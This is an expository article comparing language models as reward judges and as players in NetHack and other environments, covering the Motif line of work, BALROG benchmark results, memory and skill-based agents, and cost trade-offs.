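Judging is often easier for a language model than playing, as Motif's designers assumed. Its mistakes also do less harm when it judges, because a single wrong answer among 500,000 comparisons hardly changes the reward model, while a wrong action during play can kill the hero.

Early tests supported the premise. Language models made almost no progress as players in the Motif and MaestroMotif experiments. They also did poorly in early results on the BALROG benchmark, whose *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists an average progress of 1.57% for o1-preview, the best model tested at that point, and 0.37% for GPT-4o. The best single game, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached dungeon level 3.

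### Judging and playing in four environments

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared language models as judges and as players in NetHack, the word game Wordle, MiniWob-Hard (a set of hard web-page tasks) and MetaWorld (a robot-arm simulator). The study tried four ways of getting a reward from a language model. It used Llama 3 for text observations and PaliGemma, which accepts images, for pictures. Agents then trained on each reward, without any reward from the environment.

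| Source of the reward | What the language model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Compares two observations, as in Motif | The only method that worked in all four environments |
| Direct score | Writes a number for each observation | Nearly as good on the web tasks, but well behind on harder ones such as NetHack |
| Code | Writes a program that calculates the reward | Depended heavily on whether the program had symbolic features to read |
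| Similarity | Supplies numerical representations of the observation and the goal, which a formula compares | Worst overall |

The last result seems to conflict with the ONI experiments, where a simple word-matching reward did nearly as well as Motif. But those agents also received an extrinsic reward, and the goal used for word matching included a person's hint about monsters, gold and stairs. The result for code is more favorable than the table suggests, because code could do as well as preferences with enough information about how the environment works.

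The researchers used GPT-4o, a more capable model than either judge, as the player. They asked it to reason step by step, showed it example solutions and had it criticize and improve its own answers. It matched the preference-trained agents on the web tasks, where the actions are close to ordinary language, but did badly in the other three environments.

This comparison gave the judge a large advantage, because reinforcement learning turned its preferences into a policy over many games, while GPT-4o had to play without any training on the task. The result shows that agents trained on a language model's preferences beat a language model playing without practice, but not how well a language model could play if it also learned from its games.

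Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the model played badly because it didn't understand what actions do. To test this, they gave it an observation and an action and asked which of two observations came next. In a second test, they gave it two successive observations and asked which of two actions had led from the first to the second. They sampled the wrong option at random, and guessing would be right half the time. The model did relatively poorly on both tests.

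That may explain much of the failure on NetHack, but not all the results. The researchers also say poor understanding could have limited the player on MiniWob-Hard, though it matched the preference-trained agents there. They think something else contributed to its failure at Wordle.

### What the preferences contributed

The same study found evidence that the annotator's reward resembles a value function, an agent's estimate of the reward still to come. Klissarov and colleagues measured how closely preference-based rewards tracked the value functions of agents at different stages of training. These rewards correlated more strongly with value functions from late in training than with early ones, and more strongly than the environment reward did. In Wordle, where the researchers could program a near-optimal player, the correlation was almost perfect.

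They also tried to replace Motif's episodic count, which is hard to define in environments where observations rarely repeat exactly. They showed the annotator pairs of NetHack observation sequences instead of pairs of single observations, and changed the prompt to discourage repetition. This worked about as well as counting, but only when the reward depended on recent history and the annotator labeled new data during training. Performance collapsed when the dataset was fixed.

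The researchers attribute the collapse to frequent changes in the policy. A fixed dataset can't include every loop that a new policy might fall into, such as stepping on and off the same dagger. Motif's count catches these loops because it is based on what the agent has just done.

### When the judge doesn't know the environment

A model also needs some knowledge of a task to judge it well. In one MetaWorld task, agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma was also bad at predicting correct captions for images of the task. Its perplexity was 16, about as uncertain as choosing each piece of text from 16 equally likely options.

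Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions for images from the task and trained PaliGemma to predict the captions. About 100 captioned images were enough to improve the agents significantly. PaliGemma's scores on general visual reasoning tests fell only slightly, and its score on one test rose.

They then trained PaliGemma to act by having it imitate an expert on the same task. Whenever it improved significantly, it also suffered a severe loss of general abilities. They still conclude that training a model to act can be the better choice when only performance on the task matters. Training it to judge is more attractive when the model has other uses.

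### Language models playing NetHack in 2026

The research group Epoch AI's *BALROG* page describes the benchmark's standard set-up, in which the model receives instructions, a list of valid actions and a text version of the screen at every step, then picks an action. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists averages from the benchmark's leaderboard, including 6.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 20.6% in its best game, the highest of any game on the leaderboard.

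Fox and colleagues got further by giving models a better memory. Their system writes every observation, action and outcome to a log, which the model can search by writing code. The model can also use code to analyze the map, such as to find a route. It submits up to 30 actions at a time, and the system interrupts the sequence if the hero takes damage or a new monster appears.

| Model | Set-up | Progress | Type of figure |
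|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | BALROG standard | 1.6% | Average |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | BALROG standard | 2.0% | Average |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | BALROG standard | 2.6% | Average |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BALROG standard | 6.8% | Average |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG standard | 20.6% | Best of 5 games |
| GPT-5.6 | Code and full log | 25.7% | Best of 10 first attempts |
| GPT-5.6 | Code and full log | 40.8% | Best game in 10 sets of 5 attempts |

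BALROG bases these percentages on people's chances of winning, so 25.7% doesn't mean a quarter of the way through the game. None of these games ended in a win.

Best-game scores also overstate how well the models play, because NetHack results vary enormously. Fox and colleagues describe all their agents as weak on the first attempt. In their main experiment, the model played five games in the same dungeon and kept its log throughout. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. Part of this gain could come from remembering details of that dungeon, such as where the stairs are. Motif's agents had a new dungeon every game.

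Even so, these results are far better than those of the players in the Motif and MaestroMotif experiments. GPT-6 Astra played the standard set-up without coding tools or ready-made skills, so difficulty with low-level actions no longer stops a language model from getting past the opening levels.

For somewhat older models, putting knowledge of the game into practice was still a large part of the problem. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* compares GPT-5 choosing single actions with GPT-5 choosing from 78 skills written as code. It reached dungeon level 4 in 3% of games with single actions and 84% with skills. Because the model had the same knowledge of NetHack both times, this supports the 2023 argument that language models knew more about the game than they could put into practice. It also shows that reinforcement learning isn't the only way to help them use that knowledge.

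With skills, GPT-5 reached the Gnomish Mines in 47% of games, almost the same as MaestroMotif's 46%. It reached the Oracle in 6%, well below MaestroMotif's 29% for Delphi. The figures aren't strictly comparable because MaestroMotif had instructions to go to each place, while GPT-5 was playing a general game of at most 5,000 steps.

### Players that learn from their games

Unlike the player in the 2024 comparison, newer ones can practice. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let models improve without changing their weights. After every ten games, the model reviewed what had happened and revised a collection of notes, strategies and small programs for its next games. Each round used dungeons the model hadn't seen.

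Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average NetHack score from about 2,000 to 6,000. Most of the gain came in the first 11 rounds, or 110 games. A Motif agent, by contrast, trains for two billion steps, enough for a million games of 2,000 steps each. The five other models showed no reliable improvement. Claude Opus 5 went from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420, though it had learned board games more efficiently than any other model. Singh and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't separate the benefit of experience from the benefit of the extra computing used to write notes and tools.

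Reinforcement learning can also train the language model itself to play. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* trained Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, to choose among the coded skills, with the game score as the only reward. Average progress rose from 1.5% to 4.4%, and to 5.3% when the model first learned from games played by a larger one. GPT-5 averaged 4.6% with the same skills and without this training. Preferences evidently aren't necessary for a small model to reach this level, though the 78 skills contain much human knowledge about NetHack that Motif's agents lacked.

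Language models still act as judges in some of this work, but their judgments don't always become a numerical reward. In AutoMem, a 32-billion-parameter model plays NetHack and keeps notes in files. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads records of whole games, looks for points where poor notes caused trouble, and rewrites the instructions and code for note-taking. AutoMem keeps a revision only if average progress improves. Claude Opus 4.7 then selects good decisions about notes from the player's own games, and a copy of the player trains on them.

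The rewritten instructions and code raised average progress from 0.42% to 1.57%, and the training raised it to 1.85%. With only five NetHack games per version, the second increase could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues' judge can take a whole game into account, while Motif's annotator sees only two short messages and could not connect a missing note about the map with the harm it may cause hundreds of steps later.

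### Cost, speed and text

A language model that plays has to run throughout every game. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, games in which GPT-5 chose single actions cost $50.41 each on average. They lasted at most 5,000 steps, so each step cost at least one cent on average. At that price, the two billion steps of a Motif training run would cost more than $20 million. Motif's small CDGPT5 network plays about 20,000 steps per second on a single graphics card.

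Skills reduce the cost because one decision can cover many steps. With them, GPT-5 cost $6.44 per game. Qwen-3.5-27B averaged 3.4% progress at $0.46 per game.

A language model that already knows the game also doesn't need billions of training steps. Motif's annotation took roughly 360 GPU hours, collecting the dataset about 140, and training one agent about 28. If a GPU hour costs $2, that comes to a little over $1,000, which would pay for about 20 GPT-5 games with single actions, 160 with skills, or 2,300 Qwen games with skills. A language model may be cheaper for a few hundred games, but a small trained policy has a clear advantage for millions of games or for a real-time game.

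A language model acting as a judge can be much slower than the game. ONI's annotator labeled only one message for every 2,500 steps, and Motif's finished labeling before training began. A language model can also be slow as a player in NetHack, because nothing happens until the hero acts. It could not be as slow when controlling a robot arm or playing a fast action game, where events continue while it decides.

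The judge needs less text than the player, but this matters less in NetHack than it did in 2023 because existing software already turns the screen into descriptions and a text map. In other environments, someone would have to build such software or use a model that can read images. Judges may need the same help as their tasks become more specific, since messages alone were already not enough for MaestroMotif's annotator.
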